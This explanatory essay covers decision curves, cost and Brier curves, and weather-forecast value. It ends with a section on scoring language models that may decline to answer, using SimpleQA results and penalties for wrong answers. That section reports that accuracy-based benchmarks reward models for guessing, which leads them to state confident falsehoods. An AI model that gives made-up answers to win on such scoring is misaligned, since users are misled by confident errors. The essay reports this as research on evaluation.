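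*Reporting and Interpreting Decision Curve Analysis* (Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many patients would need a prostate ultrasound for each extra cancer found. Its simpler model used PSA and a rectal examination, and was built on data from 3,616 patients, of whom 313 had high-grade cancer. Adding two measurements from a rectal ultrasound raised the net benefit by 0.0114, which is equivalent to finding 1.1 more cancers per 100 patients with no extra unneeded biopsies. Doctors would therefore have to examine about 88 patients (1/0.0114) with ultrasound for each extra cancer found or, if the benefit is instead taken as fewer unneeded biopsies, about ten for each biopsy avoided. A clinic that considers this too many should keep the simpler model.

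A deployer can also decide first how many tests it would do to find one case. Vickers and colleagues give the example of investigators who would do at most 30 MRI scans to find one high-grade cancer, even if the scans were perfect. They would subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit of any model that requires a scan. If they had the same limit for ultrasound, the gain of 0.0114 in net benefit would be far too small to justify using it.

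Using ADNEX at a 10% risk threshold avoids one unneeded advanced operation for about every eight women assessed. That is easy to justify if the hospital already collects the data the model needs.

### One threshold for both the cut-off and the weight

In a decision curve, t determines both how much a false positive counts and which cases the system flags. Using the same t for both makes sense only if the scores are calibrated. Hoessly explains that if scores are too high, the system flags too many low-risk people and can become worse than acting on nobody. This is most likely for deployers whose thresholds are above the prevalence. If scores are too low, the system misses too many high-risk people and can become worse than acting on everybody, mostly for deployers whose thresholds are below the prevalence.

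A common alternative, expected cost, separates the two roles of t. The evaluator fixes the costs and then looks for the score threshold with the lowest total cost. For ADNEX and a surgeon with a risk threshold of 10%, that score threshold is the 6% mentioned earlier, which would raise the net benefit from 0.443 to 0.446. Millard and colleagues suggest plotting this best achievable result as a second curve beside the ordinary decision curve.

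The right curve depends on how the deployer will use the scores. If surgeons will read a 10% score as a 10% risk, the ordinary curve is appropriate because it includes the harm from taking miscalibrated scores at face value. If the deployer will recalibrate the scores first, the ordinary curve understates the system's net benefit. Kerr and colleagues accept decision curves for miscalibrated models as a description of current practice, but argue that it is inconsistent to choose a threshold rationally and then apply it to scores known to be wrong.

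A miscalibrated system can still be useful. Vickers and colleagues also plotted a hypothetical statistical model for prostate biopsies with an AUROC of 0.82. The true risks were about 50% higher than the model predicted, but it still beat both defaults at risk thresholds from 5% to 20%. A hospital that looked only at a calibration plot could easily have rejected it.

The calculation also assumes that people act on their thresholds. A doctor and patient may agree on a 10% threshold, but an anxious doctor may still recommend a biopsy at a lower risk. Only a study of what doctors do with the model can measure this.

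### When people differ in their costs

Net benefit assumes that every true positive is equally beneficial and every false positive equally harmful, whatever the person's predicted risk. If these benefits and harms differ between groups, reading the curve at a different threshold for each group can be misleading. Kerr and colleagues show this with two models and two groups of patients, where only model I works equally well in both groups.

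| Group | Risk threshold | Model I | Model II, according to the curve for all patients | Model II, true value in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | **0.202** | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.140 | 0.134 | **0.191** |

Model I is much better for group 1 and much worse for group 2, but the curves for all patients make it look slightly better for both. Drawing a separate curve for each group that has its own threshold avoids this problem.

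Kerr and colleagues go further, saying that decision curves are not useful if every patient has a personal threshold. Vickers and colleagues think that a range of thresholds accounts for differences in preference. Both can be right, depending on whether people's thresholds are related to how well the system works for them. If some patients dislike biopsies more than others, but the model works equally well for all of them, each can be represented by a point on the same curve. In Elkan's example, however, the bank's threshold depends on the size of the payment, and fraud may be more common or harder to detect in large payments, so the bank would need separate curves for different sizes.

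### Why net benefits do not add up across thresholds

Averaging a decision curve into a single number is problematic because the unit of net benefit, one true positive, need not have the same value at different thresholds. Suppose deployer X considers a miss as bad as a false alarm, and deployer Y considers it 20 times as bad. The table shows how much this matters for systems A and B from the earlier example, giving the net benefit per 1,000 cases when each deployer uses the best setting of each system.

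| Unit | A for X | A for Y | A, total | B for X | B for Y | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 51 | 76 | **127** | 31 | 86 | 117 |
| False alarms avoided | 51 | 1,520 | 1,571 | 31 | 1,720 | **1,751** |

X prefers A and Y prefers B in either unit, but which system has the better total depends on the unit. The first row assumes that finding a positive case is worth the same to X and Y, and the second assumes that a false alarm is equally bad for both. We can't tell from their thresholds which assumption is closer to the truth, because a deployer's threshold depends only on how bad a false alarm is for them relative to missing a positive case.

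Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, make this argument against earlier proposals to average decision curves. They imagine two equally large groups with thresholds of 10% and 11%. Treatment makes little difference to the first group but is a matter of life and death for the second. An average that weighted the two groups equally would be a poor guide to choosing one model for both.

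The same problem arises when one score informs several decisions. British doctors use QRISK, a model of cardiovascular risk, to decide on lifestyle advice, help with quitting smoking, statins, blood pressure drugs and how often to see a patient. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many cardiovascular events as statins do, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues would add half of its net benefit to that of the statins. For a whole range of interventions, they propose the continuous net benefit:

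∫ w(t) × [TP(t)/t − FP(t)/(1 − t)] dt, from 0 to 1,

where TP(t) and FP(t) are shares of all cases, and

w(t) = benefit × harm / (benefit + harm).

Here, benefit is the value of the intervention at threshold t for a positive case, and harm is the loss it causes for a negative one. Since t = harm / (benefit + harm), w(t)/t is the benefit and w(t)/(1 − t) is the harm. The formula therefore adds up the benefits of all interventions on positive cases and subtracts the harms of all interventions on negative ones.

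The weight w depends mostly on whichever is smaller, the benefit to a positive case or the harm to a negative case. For example, if a treatment gives a positive case ten extra years of healthy life and takes half a year from a negative case, w is 0.48. Raising the benefit to 15 years barely changes w, while raising the harm to one year almost doubles it. In preventive medicine, harms are usually much smaller than benefits, so interventions that can do serious harm get the most weight.

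Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on four ways of predicting cardiovascular disease, using data from the Framingham Heart Study. For decisions about lifestyle advice and monitoring, they consulted a clinician and chose weights that rose as the threshold approached 10%, with little weight below 5%. The full model scored 8.3 true positives per 100 people, and a version that showed doctors only whether a patient's risk was above or below 10% scored 8.2. A smaller model and a simple rule based on four risk markers both scored 7.3. A plain average of net benefit from 5% to 10% ranked the four in the same order, so choosing the weights carefully made no practical difference here. The weights would matter more for models whose curves cross. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend the measure only as an addition to the decision curve, and only if someone can at least roughly justify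 the weights.

### Common misreadings

A deployer has to choose a threshold before reading the net benefit off the curve. Using the threshold where the curve is highest is a tempting mistake. Nearly every decision curve is highest at the left, because false positives count for almost nothing when t is close to zero. Even acting on everybody has a net benefit close to the maximum there. As Kerr and colleagues point out, the data behind a curve consist only of predicted risks and outcomes. The curve would look the same whether the intervention was a leaflet or an operation, so it cannot show which threshold is right.

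*Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) comes close to making this mistake. It notes that the model's net benefit is highest at low thresholds and suggests that the model may be especially valuable for finding patients early. But the line for referring everyone is also highest there, so the height of the model's curve isn't evidence that the model is especially valuable.

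Others look for the threshold at which the system has the largest lead over the defaults, but with calibrated scores this is always the prevalence, so it reflects how common positive cases are rather than how a deployer should treat them. Below the prevalence, the better default is acting on everybody, and the system's lead grows as the threshold rises because each false positive it avoids counts for more. Above the prevalence, the better default is acting on nobody, and the lead shrinks as the threshold rises because each false positive the system causes counts for more.

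*Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) tests a model that looks for cancer that has spread to the liver. The model beat both defaults at thresholds from about 30% to 75%. The paper places the optimum near 50%, the default setting, and infers that the model gives the greatest clinical advantage there. But a clinic that considers a missed metastasis nine times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 10%, whatever the shape of the curve. The model did not beat both defaults at that threshold, so the clinic has no reason to use it.

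The same paper cites as a strength that the model's net benefit stayed above that of treating everyone at high thresholds. Treating nobody also achieves this whenever t is above the prevalence, so the comparison that matters is with whichever default is better at the deployer's threshold. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) handles this correctly for a model that detects a heart valve defect in ultrasound images. It reports that the model beats treating everyone only above a threshold of about 23%, and that treating everyone is slightly better below that.

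Readers can also mistake net benefit for an overall score for the system. A perfect system has a net benefit of only 0.01 if 1% of cases are positive, so ADNEX's 0.443 is not comparable with a result from a population where the disease is rare. Two systems with the same net benefit can create very different workloads. At a threshold of 10%, finding 50 positive cases with no false alarms gives the same net benefit as finding 60 with 90 false alarms. Developers should therefore publish the counts of true and false positives along with the curve.

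### Uses outside medicine

Decision curves are still rare outside medicine, and there is little sign that developers use them for language models. Flores and colleagues recommend them to machine learning researchers and prove that they are closely related to the Brier score. Nothing in the calculation is specific to medicine. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that lenders and fraud investigators also act when a probability crosses a threshold, although the paper does not use decision curves.

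A developer could publish a table like this one, which uses the detector of unsafe prompts that Chegini and colleagues tested. It gives the net benefit of each setting, in units of unsafe prompts blocked, for the earlier hypothetical service that receives a million prompts, 10,000 of them unsafe. The strict settings have a false positive rate of 1%.

| Risk threshold | Reasoning, default setting | Reasoning, strict setting | No reasoning, strict setting | Block everything | Block nothing |
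|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **6,160** | 1,280 | 3,900 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −9,140 | 280 | **2,900** | −100,000 | 0 |
| 30% | −57,226 | −2,863 | −243 | −414,286 | **0** |

The detector's scores are not calibrated probabilities, so t sets only the weight of a false alarm, not the score threshold. Among these options, the strict setting without reasoning is best for a service that considers allowing an unsafe prompt about 2.5 to 38 times as bad as blocking a safe one. The default setting with reasoning is best from there up to about 360 times, and blocking everything is best above that. Below about 2.5 times, the service should not use the detector at any of these settings.

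## Comparing systems when costs are known only within a range

A developer choosing which version of a system to release, or a buyer choosing one system for many sites, may know only that the relevant risk thresholds lie between, say, 5% and 40%. If one system does better throughout that range, the choice does not depend on the exact thresholds. If the best system changes within the range, someone has to decide how much weight to give each threshold.

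### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, plot the expected cost of errors directly. Their horizontal axis combines prevalence with the two costs:

x = prevalence × C_FN / (prevalence × C_FN + (1 − prevalence) × C_FP).

Near x = 0 only false alarms matter, and near x = 1 only misses do. The vertical axis is the expected cost as a share of the cost of getting every case wrong:

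x × (1 − TPR) + (1 − x) × FPR.

Each operating point gives a straight line from its false positive rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The strict setting of system A from the earlier example has a false positive rate of 1% and misses 40% of positive cases, so its line rises from 0.01 to 0.40. Flagging nothing gives a line from 0 up to 1, and flagging everything gives a line from 1 down to 0. A deployer works out its own x and chooses the operating point whose line is lowest there. The lowest segments form the lower envelope, which is the best the system can do at each x.

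Comparing the envelopes of systems A and B shows who should buy which:

| x | Risk threshold if 10% of cases are positive | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.016 | Above 87% | Flag nothing |
| 0.016 to 0.21 | 29% to 87% | A |
| 0.21 to 0.43 | 13% to 29% | A or B (equal) |
| 0.43 to 0.94 | 0.7% to 13% | B |
| Above 0.94 | Below 0.7% | Flag everything |

A buyer who knows only that its threshold is between 1% and 10% can therefore choose B. The plot also helps when prevalence is uncertain. For a buyer with a threshold of 10%, x is 0.5 if 10% of cases are positive, which favours B, but 0.08 if 1% are positive, which favours A.

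A ROC plot contains the same information, but in a form that is hard to read. Drummond and Holte note that where two ROC curves cross has little to do with the costs at which one system becomes better than the other. On a cost plot, the envelopes cross at exactly those costs.

Cost plots also make it easy to see when a system is worse than a simple default, such as assigning every case to the same class. Drummond and Holte roughly reproduced part of a 1999 experiment that compared ways of training classifiers at cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. On a set of sonar signals, every classifier they trained did worse than that default at ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, so the original comparison at those ratios was between options that nobody should use.

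### Brier curves

The lower envelope is optimistic because it assumes each deployer finds the best score threshold for its costs. *Brier Curves* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) instead assumes that each deployer uses its risk threshold t as the score threshold. The paper's curve plots L(t) against t, so the area under the curve is the Brier score. The gap between this curve and the lower envelope is the loss that recalibration could remove.

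The earlier ten-case test shows how to calculate the gap. A deployer with a risk threshold of 50% who trusts the scores flags five cases, which leads to two false alarms and one miss, a loss of 0.3 per case. Flagging only the cases that score 0.8 or more leads to two misses and no false alarms, a loss of 0.2 per case. Recalibration could reduce this deployer's loss by up to 0.1 per case. At a risk threshold of 25%, both curves are at 0.15, so recalibration would not reduce a deployer's loss.

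A buyer can reject different systems depending on which curve it looks at. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example with three classifiers whose Brier scores are 0.558, 0.244 and 0.240. If the buyer trusts the classifiers' scores, the first classifier loses to both of the others at every threshold. If the buyer uses the best score thresholds, the first classifier beats each of the others over a small range of costs. As with decision curves, the right comparison depends on whether the buyer will recalibrate the scores.

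Recalibration may not close the whole gap. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recalibrated a naive Bayes model using isotonic regression on its training data, then plotted both curves for separate test data. The Brier curve moved closer to the envelope overall, but recalibration failed for thresholds between 20% and 40%.

### Why losses at different thresholds are hard to add up

Millard and colleagues prove that net benefit and the Brier curve are linked by

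NB(t) = prevalence − L(t) / (2(1 − t)).

The net benefit curve and the Brier curve rank the same system first at any one threshold. Their totals over several thresholds can rank different systems first, because net benefit fixes the value of a true positive, while the Brier curve fixes the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative at 2.

For deployers X and Y, A had the better total earlier when benefit was measured in true positives, and B did when it was measured in false alarms avoided. With costs that add up to 2, the two systems have almost the same total loss per 1,000 cases, 95 for A and 96 for B.

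Millard and colleagues examine when each scale is appropriate. Suppose a treatment has the same price and side effects for everyone who gets it, but helps only people who would otherwise fall ill. The price and side effects reduce the benefit of treating a positive case and increase the harm of treating a negative one by the same amount. Adding the benefit and the harm cancels them out, leaving only the good that the treatment does. The Brier scale therefore suits a set of treatments that are equally effective but differ in price or side effects. It does not suit a choice between lifestyle advice alone and lifestyle advice with statins, unless the statins have no effect.

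Net benefits can also be unsafe to add across treatments. For example, teriparatide, an osteoporosis drug, is more effective than bisphosphonates but also more expensive. Adding the two drugs' net benefits is justified only if the extra cost exactly cancels out the extra effectiveness.

### The dispute over the Brier score

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) argues that doctors should not use the Brier score to decide which test or model to adopt. Its main example is the pair of tests described earlier, one sensitive and one specific, for a hypothetical disease that affects 20% of patients. The disease is fatal if missed but easy to cure, so low risk thresholds are appropriate. The table also gives the average loss L(t) over thresholds from 5% to 20%, which Flores and colleagues calculated in reply.

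| Option | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Average loss, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | **0.169** | **0.090** | **0.12** |
| Specific test | **0.14** | 0.098 | **0.090** | 0.18 |
| Flag everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Flag nobody | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

Assel and colleagues also set the predicted risk for each test result to the share of patients with that result who had the disease, instead of 100% or 0%. The specific test still had the better Brier score (0.117 against 0.139). They found the same problem with miscalibrated models. A model that overstated risks had a worse Brier score than one that understated them (0.171 against 0.154), although its net benefit at a 5% threshold was higher (0.158 against 0.148).

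Flores and colleagues accept that the ordinary Brier score counts thresholds no doctor would use, but they would limit the range rather than abandon the score. Limiting the range puts the sensitive test first, but it does not reproduce every ranking by net benefit. A doctor with a 5% threshold should prefer flagging everyone to using the specific test, yet the average over 5% to 20% ranks the specific test above flagging everyone, because the specific test is better at thresholds above about 12%.

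Part of the rerun by Flores and colleagues looks wrong, because a supposedly well-calibrated model has a worse Brier score (0.17) than a version of the same model that understates risk (0.15). This is impossible if the first model is well calibrated. The results for the yes-or-no tests and the two defaults are sound, and anyone can check them by hand.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Assel and colleagues say that they are not arguing against the Brier score in general, which they use themselves in early model development, and that they did not examine versions that weigh errors differently. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had already suggested limiting the range in 2011, with a "partial Brier score".

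### Averaging over a limited range

Suppose the plausible thresholds run from a to b. To clip a number means to raise it to a if it is lower than a and reduce it to b if it is higher than b. If y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, and s is the score, the average of L(t) over the range is

average over all cases of [(y − clip(s))² − (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a).

If thresholds range from 5% to 20%, deployers with thresholds above 10% miss a positive case that scores 10%, and the formula gives an average loss of (0.9² − 0.8²) / 0.15 = 1.13. A positive case that scores 20% or more adds no loss, because every deployer in the range flags it. With a = 0 and b = 1, the formula gives the ordinary Brier score.

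Flores and colleagues derive a similar version of log loss. With the sign corrected (as printed, it makes losses negative) and costs that add up to 2, it is

2 × average of ln(q* / q) / [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a))],

where q is the probability that the clipped score gives to the actual outcome, and q* is b for a positive case and 1 − a for a negative one. The two versions differ little over a narrow range. Over a range from 1% to 50%, though, half of the weight falls on thresholds below about 25% in the Brier version and below about 9% in the log-loss version.

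Both formulas assume that prevalence will be the same in use as in the test, and that each deployer treats the scores as probabilities and uses its own t as the score threshold. Flores and colleagues also assume that a flag has the same downside whether or not the case is positive, and that leaving a positive case unflagged is equally bad at every threshold. This last assumption is reasonable if patients agree about the value of survival but disagree about the side effects of treatment. It is less reasonable for prostate biopsies. Millard and colleagues note that younger men have lower thresholds partly because they have more years of life to lose, so the average gives too little weight to the people with the most at stake.

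A score limited to the range from a to b is also proper but not strictly proper. It treats all predicted probabilities below a as equal, and likewise all those above b, so a good result is no evidence that the system's probabilities outside the range are accurate.

### A ranking reversed for breast cancer

Doctors can give tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but the recommended risk threshold varies from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues used data from a US screening consortium to compare two logistic regressions and two models built with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They trained one of the XGBoost models for a threshold of 2%.

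| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss | Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | Log loss, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without breast density | 0.601 | **0.0263** | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with breast density | **0.606** | **0.0263** | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | **0.0263** | **0.155** | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, trained for 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | **0.000545** | **0.0123** |

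The model with by far the worst overall Brier score has 18% less loss than the others in the range that matters. Its poor overall score comes from high thresholds that no doctor would use for this decision. Flores and colleagues also report that moderate changes to the range do not alter the ranking.

The table leaves out the option of giving every woman tamoxifen. Its limited scores are sums over the range, not divided by its width. On this scale, treating everyone has a loss of at most 0.03² − 0.0166² = 0.000624, since no cancers go untreated. The three models with the better overall scores are therefore worse, on average over this range, than treating everyone. The fourth model's loss is roughly a tenth lower than that of treating everyone, if 2% to 3% of the women had cancer, as the Brier scores suggest.

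The winning model is slightly worse than the logistic regressions at ranking women by risk, so its advantage probably comes from more accurate probabilities near 2%. Recalibrating the logistic regressions might have been enough to match it.

### How the choice of range can change the winner

A developer who has already seen the results can pick a range in which its own system wins. If 10% of cases are positive and every deployer uses the best available setting, system B has a lower average loss than system A over thresholds from 5% to 40%, but A has the lower average loss from 5% to 50%. If the average over that wider range uses the weights of the log-loss version, B wins again. All three results are correct, so either developer could truthfully advertise its system as the better one.

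The best protection is to fix the range and the weighting before the test. Flores and colleagues recommend choosing the range the same way as for a decision curve. The developer should publish the range, the reasons for it, and the full loss curves, including the lines for flagging everything and flagging nothing. It should also state where the ranking changes. In this example, it would report that B has the lower average for ranges that start at 5% and end below about 43%. A buyer with a narrower range can then ignore the average and read the curves.

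### How weather forecasters report value to different users

Weather forecasters have long faced the same problem, because one forecast serves many users. In their standard model, a user can pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L if bad weather comes. Protection costs C whether or not the bad weather arrives, so a false alarm costs C and a miss costs L − C more than protecting would have. The risk threshold is therefore C/L. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, describe the usual measure, relative economic value:

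(expense without a forecast − expense with the forecast) / (expense without a forecast − expense with a perfect forecast).

A user without a forecast knows only how often the event happens, and either always or never pays for protection, whichever is cheaper. A value of 0 means the forecast is no better than that choice, and 1 means it is perfect. Deployer Y, for example, would get a value of 0.69 from system B and 0.47 from system A. Forecasters plot the value against C/L so each user can look up the value at its own ratio.

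Developers of AI weather models use these plots too. Google DeepMind's GenCast produces many possible forecasts, and the share that include an event serves as the event's probability. Price and colleagues imagine a city that could prepare for extreme heat the next day for a twentieth of what it would lose if unprepared. For this city, GenCast had 1.9 times the relative economic value of the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

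*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) shows how much the better choice of forecast can depend on the user. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, a single forecast had value only for ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, while a set of many forecasts had value from 0.01 to 0.71. From day 7, the value of the set shifted towards lower ratios, and the single forecast kept a little value above about 0.3. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) likewise found that users with high ratios should prefer a different rainfall product from users whose ratio is close to the event's frequency.

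Models often perform poorly at very low ratios. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that models struggled to provide value below a ratio of 0.01 for rain and wind, among other variables. For users with ratios this low, a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A set of 50 forecasts, the number used to test GenCast, cannot express any probability between 0% and 2%, so it is too coarse to serve these users well.

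Readers also have to check how a paper sets the threshold. *Probabilistic Transformers* uses each user's ratio as the probability threshold, as a Brier curve does. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which tests six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, tries every threshold and reports the highest value. This corresponds to the lower envelope. The second kind of plot hides miscalibration, so a miscalibrated model can look better in it than in the first.

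As with a system's lead on a decision curve, the position of the peak reflects only how common the event is. Averaging has the same limits as in medicine. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) notes that if users' ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a forecast's overall value equals its Brier skill score, the share by which the forecast improves on the Brier score of always stating the event's frequency. The paper traces this result to 1969. Almost half a century later, Assel and colleagues objected to assuming that even spread in medicine.

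## Language models that may decline to answer

A language model can decline a question, for example by replying that it does not know. For a deployer, choosing between answering and declining is the same kind of choice as flagging a case or leaving it alone. A right answer is a true positive, a wrong answer is a false positive, and declining loses any right answer the model would have given. How often a model should decline therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Someone looking for pub quiz ideas may want a guess, while a nurse checking a dose would probably prefer no answer to a wrong one.

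### How accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. Naming a random date gives it a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while declining gives it none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that declining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the right answer, so accuracy in effect uses a risk threshold of 0. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, which helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence.

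Kalai and colleagues checked how ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards score a model that declines to answer. Nine grade each response as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the software-repair test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors, so a made-up answer may score higher than an honest refusal.

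Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and declining to answer makes little sense on some of them, such as IFEval, which checks whether a text follows instructions like avoiding commas. But Google and OpenAI quote scores on several of the ten when they release models, so these scores matter to developers.

### Putting the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a risk threshold t to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and explain the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With this penalty, answering is worthwhile on average only if the chance of being right is above t. Over a whole test, the average score is

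share right − share wrong × t/(1 − t).

This score is net benefit, where acting means answering the question. Declining every question scores 0, just as acting on no cases does. A model scores above 0 only if more than a fraction t of the answers it gives are right.

The 2025 paper suggests thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. The middle penalty is a misprint, because the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. A penalty of 2 would make it worthwhile to answer at any confidence above 67%.

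The same researchers developed the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They call a question "open rubric" if the model can see how the test scores errors and refusals, and "closed rubric" if it cannot. They also describe an equivalent scale that is easier to grasp. It gives 1 for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so if declining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The two scales rank models identically at any one threshold, but rankings based on averages over several thresholds can differ, because the second scale shrinks the differences between models at high thresholds.

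The American SAT once penalised wrong answers, but telling a model the penalty is new. Kalai and colleagues argue that the ideal penalty depends on the application and the users, so developers would never agree on a single hidden one. If the test states the penalty, its exact value matters less, and one model can be the best at every threshold by adjusting how often it declines. They also want the main benchmarks to state penalties, because few leaderboards include specialised tests of made-up answers.

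### Two models that did not know the penalty

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The older model scores higher on accuracy. The table scores the same results at other thresholds, in points per 100 questions.

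| Risk threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 22 | **24** | 0 |
| 10% | 0.11 | **19.1** | 15.7 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.33 | **13.3** | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −4 | −51 | **0** |
| 90% | 9 | −212 | −651 | **0** |

The older model gives 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 2/49, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4%. To prefer it, a deployer would have to consider a right answer almost 25 times as good as a wrong answer is bad. The published percentages are rounded, so the threshold at which the models tie could be anywhere from 2% to 6%. When Kalai and colleagues ran the two models again, both got fewer questions right, and the models tied at a threshold of about 8%. On either set of results, few deployers should prefer the older model.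 Deployers with thresholds above about 46% should use neither.

Nobody told either model the penalty, so these scores show only how each model's default behaviour would suit different deployers. They resemble results for a detector fixed at one setting. A model told that a wrong answer would lose it 9 points might have declined far more often.

Kalai and colleagues also tested the opposite instruction, telling both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess. The newer model then declined only 1.5% of the questions instead of 63%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of the older model's 20.2%. The older model had led on accuracy because it guessed more often. For every 100 questions, the newer model gave about 62 more answers but got only about 6 more right, so a deployer with a threshold above about 9% was better off when the model declined those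 questions.

### What changes when models know the penalty

In the main experiment in the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA to see whether a developer would adopt a simple safeguard against made-up answers. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it declines. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

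| Model | No penalty, not told | No penalty, told | Penalty of 1, not told | Penalty of 1, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard makes every model look worse on ordinary accuracy (first column), so a developer who cares about leaderboards would reject it. With an open rubric, it helps every model, with or without a penalty. The second column is weaker evidence than it looks because declining has no benefit without a penalty, so the safeguard there uses a different procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The third column also shows that a hidden penalty would have been enough to make the safeguard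 attractive.

The better argument for open rubrics is that models do adjust to a stated penalty. With no safeguard in place, stating the penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second, GPT-5 third and Grok 4 last when the penalty was hidden, and stating it reversed the order of these three. The researchers used default settings and warn that this is not a controlled comparison of the models, but it shows that a deployer cannot safely predict a model's score under a stated penalty from its score under a hidden one.

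The adjustment was too small at strict thresholds. At 75% and 90%, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, even though their instructions stated the penalty. For example, when the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right. A deployer with either threshold would have done better with a model that declined every question.

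Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so closed-rubric results are closer to everyday use. But a company that builds a product on a model can put its threshold in the standing instructions that the model receives with every question, so it needs the open-rubric results.

### Curves of error against coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers instead of declining. An error-coverage curve shows the share of the model's answers that are wrong at each level of coverage. It has the same purpose as a table of error rates at every score threshold.

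One way to build it is to have the model answer every question and record its confidence in each answer. The evaluator then lowers a confidence cut-off step by step, as for a table of error rates, and treats every answer below the cut-off as declined. The table shows a hypothetical model's results on 100 questions, with its score at three risk thresholds.

| Confidence cut-off | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Score, t = 10% | Score, t = 50% | Score, t = 90% |
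|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 37.8 | 36 | **20** |
| 70% | 60% | 52 | 8 | 13% | 51.1 | **44** | −20 |
| 50% | 80% | 61 | 19 | 24% | 58.9 | 42 | −110 |
| None | 100% | 64 | 36 | 36% | **60** | 28 | −260 |

A deployer can calculate the average score per question from any point on the curve:

coverage × (1 − error rate / (1 − t)).

When choosing a point, a deployer should consider the error rate among the added answers as well as the overall error rate. Moving from the second row to the third adds 20 answers, of which 11 (55%) are wrong, so a deployer with a threshold of 50% should stop at the second row, even though the third row's overall error rate is only 24%. The curve also depends on how hard the questions are. If the deployer's users ask easier questions than those in the test, the error rate at full coverage will be lower than the curve shows.

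The other way is to ask all the questions again at each of several stated thresholds, such as 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and plot the coverage and error rate from each run. This takes more computation, but it needs no access to confidence scores and measures the model's own decisions about when to answer. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly those questions on which its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold.

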